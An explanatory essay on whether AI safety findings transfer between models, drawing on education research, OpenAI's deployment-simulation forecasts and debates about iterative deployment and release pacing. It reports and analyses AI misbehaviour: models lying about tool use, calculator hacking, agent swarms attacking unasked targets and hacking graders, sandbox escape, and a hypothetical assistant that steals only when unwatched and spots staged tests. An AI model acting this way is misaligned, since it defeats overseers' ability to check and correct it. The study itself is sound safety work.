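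In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught. The incidents of 2026 do not quite contradict this. Anthropic's audits did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, but the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, so a test could have revealed the fault if somebody had thought of it. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took such actions in about 30 per cent of runs.

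Inspecting a model's internal activity is the most promising check that does not rely on what the model writes. A complete account of how a model works would leave few faults hidden, but Anthropic has moved away from that goal, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move. Lindsey describes a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into words, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

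The Mythos 5 investigation shows the current limits of these tools. They gave Anthropic only weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, and the company had to weigh this alongside the reruns. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the translations can contain false claims, so auditors should confirm a repeated theme by other means before they report it. The article also warns developers against rewarding models for translations that look harmless, because the models might then learn only to produce that appearance.

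## Whether findings transfer to another setting or model

Each deployment gives a developer evidence about one model, used by one set of people over a few months. By the time its researchers have analysed the conversations, the developer is usually preparing a successor and wants to apply the findings to it. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on this transfer, but findings about one model may not hold for the next. Education researchers face the same problem whenever a school adopts a lesson that worked elsewhere.

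### Local findings

Design researchers mostly respond by claiming less. Hoadley says they publish results without expecting them to hold everywhere, and he calls the outcome a "local science". How a lesson turns out depends on the design and on human psychology, but also on the pupils' past experiences and their school, which will be different when another school copies the design.

Their theories are also what Svihla (2014), in *Advances in Design-Based Research*, calls "humble", a word Cobb and colleagues had used for theories about learning in one subject area rather than learning in general. Svihla's team built online exercises in which students play a professional advising an invented client. A biology student might counsel a couple worried about sickle cell disease, and a nutrition student might advise a pregnant woman with diabetes. The team went through six versions of the exercises,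 in a rural high school, a wealthy suburban high school and a university.

Students learned in all these places, but only when they understood the role. In the second version, high-school pupils playing interns did not know what an internship was, so the designers added an explanation. University students felt that comparing their own answer with an expert's was like real professional work, but the team struggled to write feedback for the younger pupils that did not feel like school. Knowing the condition for success is more useful to a teacher elsewhere than knowing only that the students learned. The evidence is slight, since the six trials had between 14 and 48 students each, and Svihla's summary includes no comparison with ordinary lessons.

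Larger projects try a design in many settings at once. Svihla describes a four-year partnership with four American school districts that wanted better mathematics teaching. In each cycle, the researchers recorded what the districts meant to do and what they actually did. School leaders had been receiving general training in how to give teachers feedback, but the researchers found that these leaders could not tell good mathematics teaching from bad, so they recommended training in the mathematics itself. Working in four districts let the team see which strategies worked across districts and under what conditions.

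### Lethal mutations

People who adopt a design also change it, often without realising that they have changed anything important. Brown and Campione call a change that destroys the point of the design a "lethal mutation". *Lethal mutations in education and how to prevent them* (Jones and Wiliam, 2022) attributes the phrase to Ed Haertel and gives some current examples. Recalling something from memory helps people retain it, which is one of the best-established findings in educational psychology. Some schools have therefore told teachers to include a recall exercise in every lesson, whatever the subject and however old the pupils. It is also sensible for teachers to know what a lesson is for, but some schools have turned this into a rule that pupils must copy the lesson's aims into their books.

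In both examples, the school has kept the part an inspector can see. Jones and Wiliam reserve the term for sound ideas put into practice badly. They do not apply it to teaching pupils according to their "learning styles", because the evidence never supported that idea.

Education Week (1996) reported that schools adopted Brown's own reciprocal teaching widely and sometimes misinterpreted it, partly because it fitted so well with the reading groups most teachers already ran. Brown wanted children to read to learn something, but a teacher could add her four strategies to an existing group while the children still read to prove that they could.

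Every classroom needs some changes, so designers cannot prevent this by forbidding them. Svihla describes productive adaptation, in which teachers preserve a few "invariant principles" and adjust the rest to suit their pupils. Teachers must then know which parts to preserve, so Jones and Wiliam want them to understand the research behind a technique before they modify it.

Safeguards for AI could mutate in the same way. Suppose another company copies the monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running model, finds that customers dislike being asked whether a paused session may continue, and sets every request to be approved automatically after thirty seconds. The monitor still flags the same actions and the logs record the pauses, but often nobody decides whether the session should continue. If OpenAI's published account said only that a monitor had reduced serious failures, the second company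 might reasonably believe it had the same protection.

### A finding that expired

A design can also stop working without being changed. When Hoadley and his colleagues first brought web-based discussion software into a science class in the 1990s, fewer than a tenth of the pupils had ever used the internet, and some needed an hour's lesson on links and the "Back" button. The pupils had no habits of online discussion, so the teacher could establish it as a place for talking seriously about science. Pupils told interviewers they would never have had such conversations with the same classmates face to face.

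Within three years the internet was everywhere, and the advantage faded. Pupils arrived with favourite websites and firm ideas about online discussion from chat rooms, and the teacher had to work to persuade them that this was different. The software could still be effective, and in the project's final study, discussion using it doubled the prevalence of correct scientific ideas among the pupils. But the researchers had lost an advantage they had not had to create, and a school that installed the program later because of their early experience would not have had it either.

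The early finding was correct about pupils who had never been online, but soon there were hardly any such pupils left. Findings about chatbots may also become outdated quickly as users gain experience. A warning message might make people check an answer when they first see it but have no effect by the fiftieth time, and a filter might stop most attackers only until they learn how it works. A developer that tested either one two years ago may not know how well it works on current users.

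### Grounds for extending a claim

Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, reviewed what justifies extending a causal claim beyond the cases studied. They start from the psychologist Lee Cronbach's distinction between two kinds of generalisation. The first is from a sample to the population it represents, for example from 6,000 cancellations to all the cancellations a chatbot handled that month. The second is to people, settings or treatments that plainly differ from those in the study, for example to next year's chatbot.

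Random sampling lets researchers generalize from a sample to the population it came from, within known margins of error. Social scientists can rarely use it fully, because the people they pick may refuse to take part and nobody can list all the possible versions of a treatment. AI companies can use it more easily because they can sample their own traffic at random. But they can't sample models that don't exist yet, so they need other grounds for expecting a finding to apply to future models.

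One basis for generalising is similarity. Donald Campbell, whose work on experiments Cook and Shadish build on, held that scientists generalise most confidently to the settings most like the one they studied. But it is hard to know which similarities matter. Cook and Shadish point out that a dolphin, like a shark, has fins and a streamlined body and lives entirely in water, but it breathes air and bears live young. Two AI models might likewise write in the same style and refuse the same requests, though only one is persistent enough to spend an hour looking for a way out of a sandbox.

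We also have more reason to expect a finding to hold in a new setting if it has already held in many different ones. Reviews of experiments on psychotherapy found that its benefits hardly varied with the therapist's training, the type of therapy or the length of treatment. This is a good reason to expect similar benefits from a new therapist, though not proof. Very few of the experiments tested psychoanalysis, so the reviewers could not say whether the finding applied to it.

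Developers can apply a finding most widely when they can explain it. In Cook and Shadish's example, someone who knows only that flicking a switch produces light can't produce it in a room without a switch, whereas someone who understands wiring and electricity can make light with whatever is available. The engineers who traced the subscription chatbot's false confirmations to timeouts could look for the same fault in any model that depends on a tool that sometimes times out. Their estimate that 0.2 per cent of cancellations went wrong would be of little use for another model or another set of merchants.

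### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation assumes that people will talk to a new model much as they talked to the old one, and it lets a developer measure afterwards how far that assumption held. Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps, where Y is the model already in use and X is its intended successor.

1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
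2. X writes the next answer, in an imitation of the product in which it will run.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misalignment that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of failures, fix the instructions for the automated graders, and count how often each failure occurs.
5. If the company releases X, the researchers run the same graders on its production traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

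The forecast from step four, r(X→Y), is the share of X's answers that contain a given failure when X answers conversations taken from Y. The rate of that failure once people are using X is r(X), and a perfect forecast would equal r(X).

The rate of hateful content in real use rose from 17.8 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations taken from GPT-5.2, the rate was 25.1, which correctly indicated a rise but was too low by a factor of about 1.6. The researchers express errors as ratios so that a forecast of double the true rate counts as just as wrong as a forecast of half.

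### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

About 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4's deployment. The rest came in roughly equal parts from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of harmful content, and most of the others were forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool had done. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

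The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The conversations used to check them had already taken place by then, but according to Williams and colleagues nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The April forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI had only the March ones when it released the model. After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in their figures for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

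One of the methods compared with the simulation was OpenAI's older one, which used a set of difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

This gap is less impressive than it first appears. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed on any of the difficult prompts, so the method could only predict no change. Without extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the older method in 7. Being unable to detect a failure that occurs in real use is a weakness, but extremist content was so rare that a handful of conversations determined whether its measured rate rose or fell. If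 smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the older method in 16.

The other baseline assumed that every failure would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its overall score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three.

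Some individual forecasts show what lies behind that average.

| Failure, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Most of GPT-5.4's rates resembled its predecessor's, so the assumption of no change was hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate had changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed by less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the larger changes because those matter most to a decision about release. However, a developer learns which rates have changed a lot only after the release, so it cannot decide beforehand to trust the simulation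 for those alone. The simulation can still provide warnings, which an assumption of no change never can. In this case it would have given OpenAI a correct warning that its new model would lie about tools three times as often.

OpenAI reports that, across all its forecasts, the predicted rate was typically off by a factor of 1.5. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, but almost any sensible method would produce a high correlation, because some failures are always common and others always rare. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation and the assumption of no change both have correlations just under 0.9.

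### Why the largest errors occurred

The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted would nearly disappear. The rate instead tripled, to about 21 times the forecast. An executive who saw only the forecast might have taken engineers off the problem.

Such an error can come from two places. People may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or the imitation of ChatGPT may have differed from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which gives r(5.4→5.4). The conversations now come from the right period, so apart from chance, any remaining gap between this figure and the real rate must come from the imitation. The total error is the product of the two parts:

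r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

The first bracket measures the error from the imitation, and the second measures the error from the change in conversations. For calculator hacking, the left-hand side is about 21. The second bracket never exceeded about 2.5 for any kind of failure, so the imitation must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Most of the other large errors also came mainly from the imitation. In some cases the two errors partly cancelled, so a forecast could look accurate by luck.

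The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate answers, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search today does not return what it returned in January. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser, so a poor imitation of the browser could easily distort its measured rate.

OpenAI regards this as good news, since engineers can improve an imitation more easily than they can predict what users will do. They can also test the imitation before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model and checking whether this reproduces its known failure rates. But the study had little chance to find large errors from changed conversations, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were close versions in the same series and people used them through the same product a few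 months apart.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. When the audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misalignment, the researchers concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 answers. That conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any new fault that appeared ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for this is the case of calculator hacking.

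Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could look for rare failures where they are most likely. Suppose a fault occurs only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1 per cent of all conversations, and in only one in 100,000 of those. Its overall rate is one in ten million, so a million random replays would probably miss it. A million replays of conversations about medicines should turn up about ten cases, and the researchers could divide the rate they found by 100 to get the overall rate. But they would first have to suspect that medicines were the problem.

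### From near transfers to distant ones

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 tested one of the easiest kinds of transfer, from one model to the next with mostly the same users. Forecasts based on recent conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75 across three such releases.

The average error rose to 2.44 times when Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 older conversations from WildChat. Its contributors had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and had agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. When the researchers used these conversations to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This method is crude, but outsiders can use it without OpenAI's permission. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, as OpenAI's graders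 can. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

A rate measured in chat is a poor guide to agents, which can do things that a chatbot has no opportunity to do. OpenAI therefore forecast agents' behaviour from about 120,000 earlier agentic coding tasks that its staff had given to GPT-5.4. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result affects what the agent does next. The researchers could not let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage they were trying to forecast. Instead, they had another model simulate the tools' replies, and gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services.

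To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A different judge might have noticed more, since the team had spent eight rounds adjusting the simulator and this judge against each other. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved at about the same rates as it had in reality. The researchers then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they give no rates from GPT-5.5's real use to compare with the forecast. The experiment therefore shows that OpenAI can imitate an agent's surroundings convincingly,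 but not whether it can predict the next agent's failures.

The study also did not test whether findings transfer from a company's staff to the public, and any lesson from internal deployment depends on that transfer. The ChatGPT data excluded employees' conversations, while the coding data included only employees' conversations. OpenAI could measure the transfer by running one model on both groups' conversations and comparing the failure rates. Until somebody does, Cook and Shadish's point about explanation is the best guide. If OpenAI is right that its long-running model forgets instructions as a task goes on, the model should forget them for any customer who sets it an equally long task. OpenAI could not infer from this how often the model would break out of a customer's sandbox, because that depends on the tasks customers set and how well they have built the sandbox.

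Training, tools and users may all differ between companies. Williams and colleagues do not know whether WildChat, a set of conversations with OpenAI's models, would predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well, and they encourage those companies to find out. For now, another company can learn from OpenAI's reports which faults to look for, but it has to measure how often they occur in its own models.

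Williams and colleagues also caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. If a company lets its chatbot make payments for the first time, its old conversations will contain no requests to pay anyone, so replaying ten million of them or searching them for rare cases will not reveal how the chatbot handles money. The long-running model was a change of this kind, since its predecessors' records could hardly have contained the tasks on which problems occurred.

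## Whether lessons from today's systems hold for much stronger ones

A developer may learn a great deal about making a chatbot safe and still not know how to control a system that can do most of its staff's work. To get from one to the other by iterative deployment, the developer needs five things to be true:

1. Each system resembles the last in the ways that matter for safety.
2. Failures show themselves.
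3. Failures are small enough to survive and reverse.
4. Developers fix causes and not only symptoms.
5. Developers have time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

OpenAI's case depends on all of these premises, though it does not list them. Users can miss a fault such as calculator hacking, and a lower failure rate may mean only that a developer has suppressed a symptom. Even a developer that noticed every failure and traced it to its cause would need the next system to be similar, the failures to be survivable, and the schedule to allow time to learn from them.

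### How much one system resembles the next

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI says the steady growth in its models' usefulness is good for safety because people get used to each improvement before the next one comes. But it calls earlier lessons "useful but not definitive" and is cautious about assuming that current training methods produce aligned models by default. It therefore looks for safety methods that improve as models do, such as having an AI write critiques that help people notice flaws. It believes that greater intelligence can help align systems smarter than any human, but admits that nobody has proved this yet.

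Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that AI progress includes "phase changes", after which old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research may all have been phase changes. He expects the most important ones to come later, when a jump in ability might both defeat a safety method and make its failure more dangerous.

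Both descriptions can be true, because a steady change in one quantity can produce a sudden change in another. Suppose a sandbox has a hole that takes an hour to find, and four successive models give up searching after 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes. A developer that counts only escapes will see none from the first three models, then one on almost every attempt by the fourth. If the developer also records how long each model searches, it has a good chance of predicting the escapes.

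The long-running model of 2026 fits this pattern, because it kept trying where earlier models had given up. The episode offers some evidence for continuity, since developers can measure persistence and track it from model to model, and OpenAI was able to respond with familiar methods. But the earlier models' good record was a poor guide to how this one would behave. The episode is good evidence for starting deployment with a small group of staff. It is weaker evidence that experience with one model prepares a developer for the next, because OpenAI learned this lesson from the new model.

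A developer can sometimes tell in advance that a new system differs in an important way. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity skill the company calls Critical. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sandbox that has held weaker models may not hold one with that ability. OpenAI identified the change through evaluations and required stronger safeguards.

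A developer could also limit how far each new version's behaviour may move from that of a version it trusts. This would work well against random drift. But a model might answer 999,999 requests in a million exactly as before and behave differently only on the one that lets it copy itself to another company's computers. The average change would be tiny, so if training happened to reward that one difference, the limit would do little to prevent it.

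Some past models may have been too weak to teach developers much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares working on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says those models could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, developers have only a short period in which models are advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet too dangerous to study.

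### The first critical try

In 2023 OpenAI proposed to deploy weaker systems first so that it would have more than one chance to get AGI right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thinks developers will still face a point where they have only one chance. However gradual the progress, he argues, some system will be the first that could prevent people from correcting it. Developers may have run a hundred weaker systems by then, but none that could have stopped them from correcting it. In his view, alignment therefore has to succeed on the first "critical" try, because after a failure nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

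This is a much weaker claim than saying that developers can learn nothing useful about alignment beforehand. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agrees that the critical try has to succeed but expects developers to learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two claims differ. A charity uses an AI assistant to prepare its payments. For a year, a clerk checks every payment before it goes out, so the assistant cannot gain by diverting money. It prepares 50,000 payments, all correct. The charity then lets the assistant send payments itself and gives it control of the accounts, logs and backups.

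An honest assistant would produce the year's record, and so would a dishonest one that stole only when it could succeed. If the charity began by thinking there was a 10 per cent chance that its assistant was dishonest in this way, it should still think so after 50,000 correct payments, and another million would not change that. Yudkowsky's claim holds in this case, because the charity first gets informative evidence when the clerk stops checking, and by then the assistant can empty the accounts and erase the backups.

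The stronger claim does not hold, because the charity could have used the year better. It could have staged opportunities to steal, for example by telling the assistant that the clerk was away. Suppose a dishonest assistant would take 30 per cent of the opportunities it believed were real, but would recognise 90 per cent of the staged ones as staged. It would then take 3 per cent of the staged ones. Ten staged opportunities would have a 26 per cent chance of exposing it, and a hundred would have a 95 per cent chance. The charity could also have trained a copy of the assistant to steal when nobody is checking, and tested whether its monitoring caught the copy.

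An assistant that recognises every staged opportunity will pass all of these tests, and a copy trained to steal may behave differently from an assistant that became dishonest in some other way. The charity could raise the assistant's spending limit gradually, first from £500 to £5,000. This is much safer than handing over everything at once, and it would expose an assistant that steals on impulse. But an assistant that plans ahead may pass up £500 to be trusted with £5 million. The charity can make the final step smaller, but it will still be giving the assistant an opportunity it has never had before.

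Christiano also compares training to selective breeding. He thinks that if careful people kept breeding humans for friendliness, the results would probably be friendly across the current range of human behaviour, and the method might break down only far beyond present human abilities. The comparison gives a reason to expect more from repeated correction than Yudkowsky does. But the breeders could still be misled by subjects who were friendly only when watched. Christiano thinks the need to succeed on the critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science. Researchers can study plenty of small failures, but nothing forces a company to solve them before it builds the next system.

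There may be no single critical moment, since several companies might each give their systems a little more power. The danger may also come before any customer uses the system. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that using a powerful model inside the company could carry unacceptable risks, as could storing it, because somebody might steal it. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) contrasts advanced AI with a faulty brake line, which does not endanger the public until the car is on the road. An advanced AI might escape from its test environment while its developers were still deciding whether it was safe.

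This complicates the case for starting with internal deployment. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that a developer can responsibly be more aggressive in a closed deployment than in an open one, because it has better options if something goes wrong. That is true as long as the developer can withdraw the model, but it might not be able to if the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

According to Amodei, in the Hugging Face incident of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack the grader that evaluated their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast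 may be wrong, but a failure can do little damage simply because the system was weak. A developer that ranks failures by the damage they did may therefore give too little attention to the ones that would matter most in a stronger model.

### Whether small repairs raise the stakes

If developers repair every small failure, they may keep AI in use until it is powerful enough to fail catastrophically. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn this worry into an argument against safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if she falls without the chalk, but may die if it helps her climb higher first. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, and they argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk.

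Their argument has four assumptions:

- AI will certainly have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that AI is likely to have when it first fails.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

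By this definition, a model that escapes from a sandbox has not had a failure. Repairing the sandbox is the chalk.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a large failure is certain to happen. Suppose repairs double the harm that the first large failure would do. If that failure is certain even with the repairs, they double the expected harm. But if they also reduce its probability from 100 to 40 per cent, the expected harm falls by a fifth.

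Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to keep pace with danger. Every safety measure relies on fallible people, rules or devices, and near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety kept pace on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one all eight billion. Repairs that prevented the early failure but left a chance of the later one would be worthwhile only if they reduced that chance to below one in 800,000. This calculation assumes that the early failure would prevent the later one, but if developers carried on regardless, both might happen.

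The reply closest to OpenAI's doctrine is that people learn from failures and so make later ones less likely. The paper's answer, in its climbing analogy, is that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This is weak because it assumes that the climber doesn't improve after a fall, which the reply denies. A better answer in the paper is that organisations may apply lessons too slowly to keep up with AI.

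They also consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is clearly right, so minimising the first disaster can be the wrong aim. They accept this, but say that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plans. For example, the town might protect itself after the village is destroyed. This reply relies on people learning from a disaster, which the paper plays down elsewhere.

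In an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader conceded that their own proposals for aligning AI were open to the objection. Another pointed out that the main safety measure many people want is a pause, which the comparison with chalk fits very badly because a pause would keep the climber where she is. The assumption that disaster is certain is also disputable. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that a later paper by Cappelen and colleagues does not substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI will engage in destructive conflict with humanity.

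The argument identifies a way iterative deployment could go wrong, though it does not show that developers should leave small failures alone. A company that has repaired fifty faults may take the repairs as a reason to build something stronger, when it should also ask why there were so many faults. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, accepts the practice on the condition that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it later released another version.

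### The pace of releases

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 after about a month. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. A harm that takes three months to develop may therefore appear after the developer has moved on to another model.

Release dates also don't show when a model was first used, because companies start using their models before the public does. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later. The post warns that such delays let a company's internal models move further ahead of anything outsiders can study. It recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

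The interval matters more when a model helps to build its successor (recursive self-improvement). Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. On that forecast, developers have little more than a year to learn from weaker systems.

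*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation in November, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future leading models more capable. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

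Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this could grow over time. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Critics object that these waits are too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how far the waits would push back three milestones.

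| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock use a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, but the reason for the small effect does not depend on the details. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They point out that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three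 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that Anthropic's experiment gains 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop and no progress occurs during each 14-day wait. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which he thinks would probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, which is the belief underlying Amodei's plan.

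These objections are mostly about how long the wait would postpone dangerous AI. A short wait could still be worthwhile if developers learned something during it that made them change their plans.

### What a wait could reveal

How much developers could learn depends on what they may do with the model in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would allow only safety testing. The developer would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of a specific model version and could not use that version for other work until a fixed period had passed. That period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

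A company can learn a good deal in two weeks about failures that are rare but quick to appear, because it can run many copies of a model at once. If a model breaks its restrictions in one of every 500 week-long tasks, a thousand copies working for a week have about an 86 per cent chance of revealing the failure. But extra copies do not help with a failure that appears only after a month of accumulated memories. The company could give the copies a month of invented memories, though these might not have the same effect as real ones. annawang expects problems with swarms, long tasks and memory to become more common in stronger models, and so suggests lengthening the wait.

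The company also needs time to notice what its tests have revealed. Anthropic did not identify its January 2026 security incident until August, months after a 90-day wait would have ended.

Repairs take time too. Anthropic's method of repeated correction may need several rounds of retraining, and a developer whose attempts keep failing in the same way is supposed to change plans. If each round of testing and retraining took three weeks, a 14-day wait would end before the first round did, a 60-day wait would allow two rounds and a 90-day wait four. The rules would also have to specify whether a repair restarts the wait. If it does, every repair delays the company further, which gives it a reason to leave minor faults alone. If it doesn't, the version the company finally uses may have had only a few days of testing.

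Amodei's proposal restricts only the use of the new model to improve future ones, so customers could presumably use it during the wait. The developer could then see how the model behaves in ordinary work before it influences its successors. *Beware delaying public deployment* favours this order for models that can automate most or all AI research, because they would be tried first where less is at stake. The post acknowledges that public release could help criminals and rival developers, but argues that it is probably still worthwhile.

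Two or three months of good behaviour with customers would still leave the developer in much the same position as the charity. A model that books travel and corrects spreadsheets has no chance to influence its successor's training, and the purpose of the wait is to keep it from getting one. During the wait, the developer could give isolated copies real research problems, check their work for sabotage and discard the results. But a copy might recognise that nobody would use its work, and behave differently when its work would be used.
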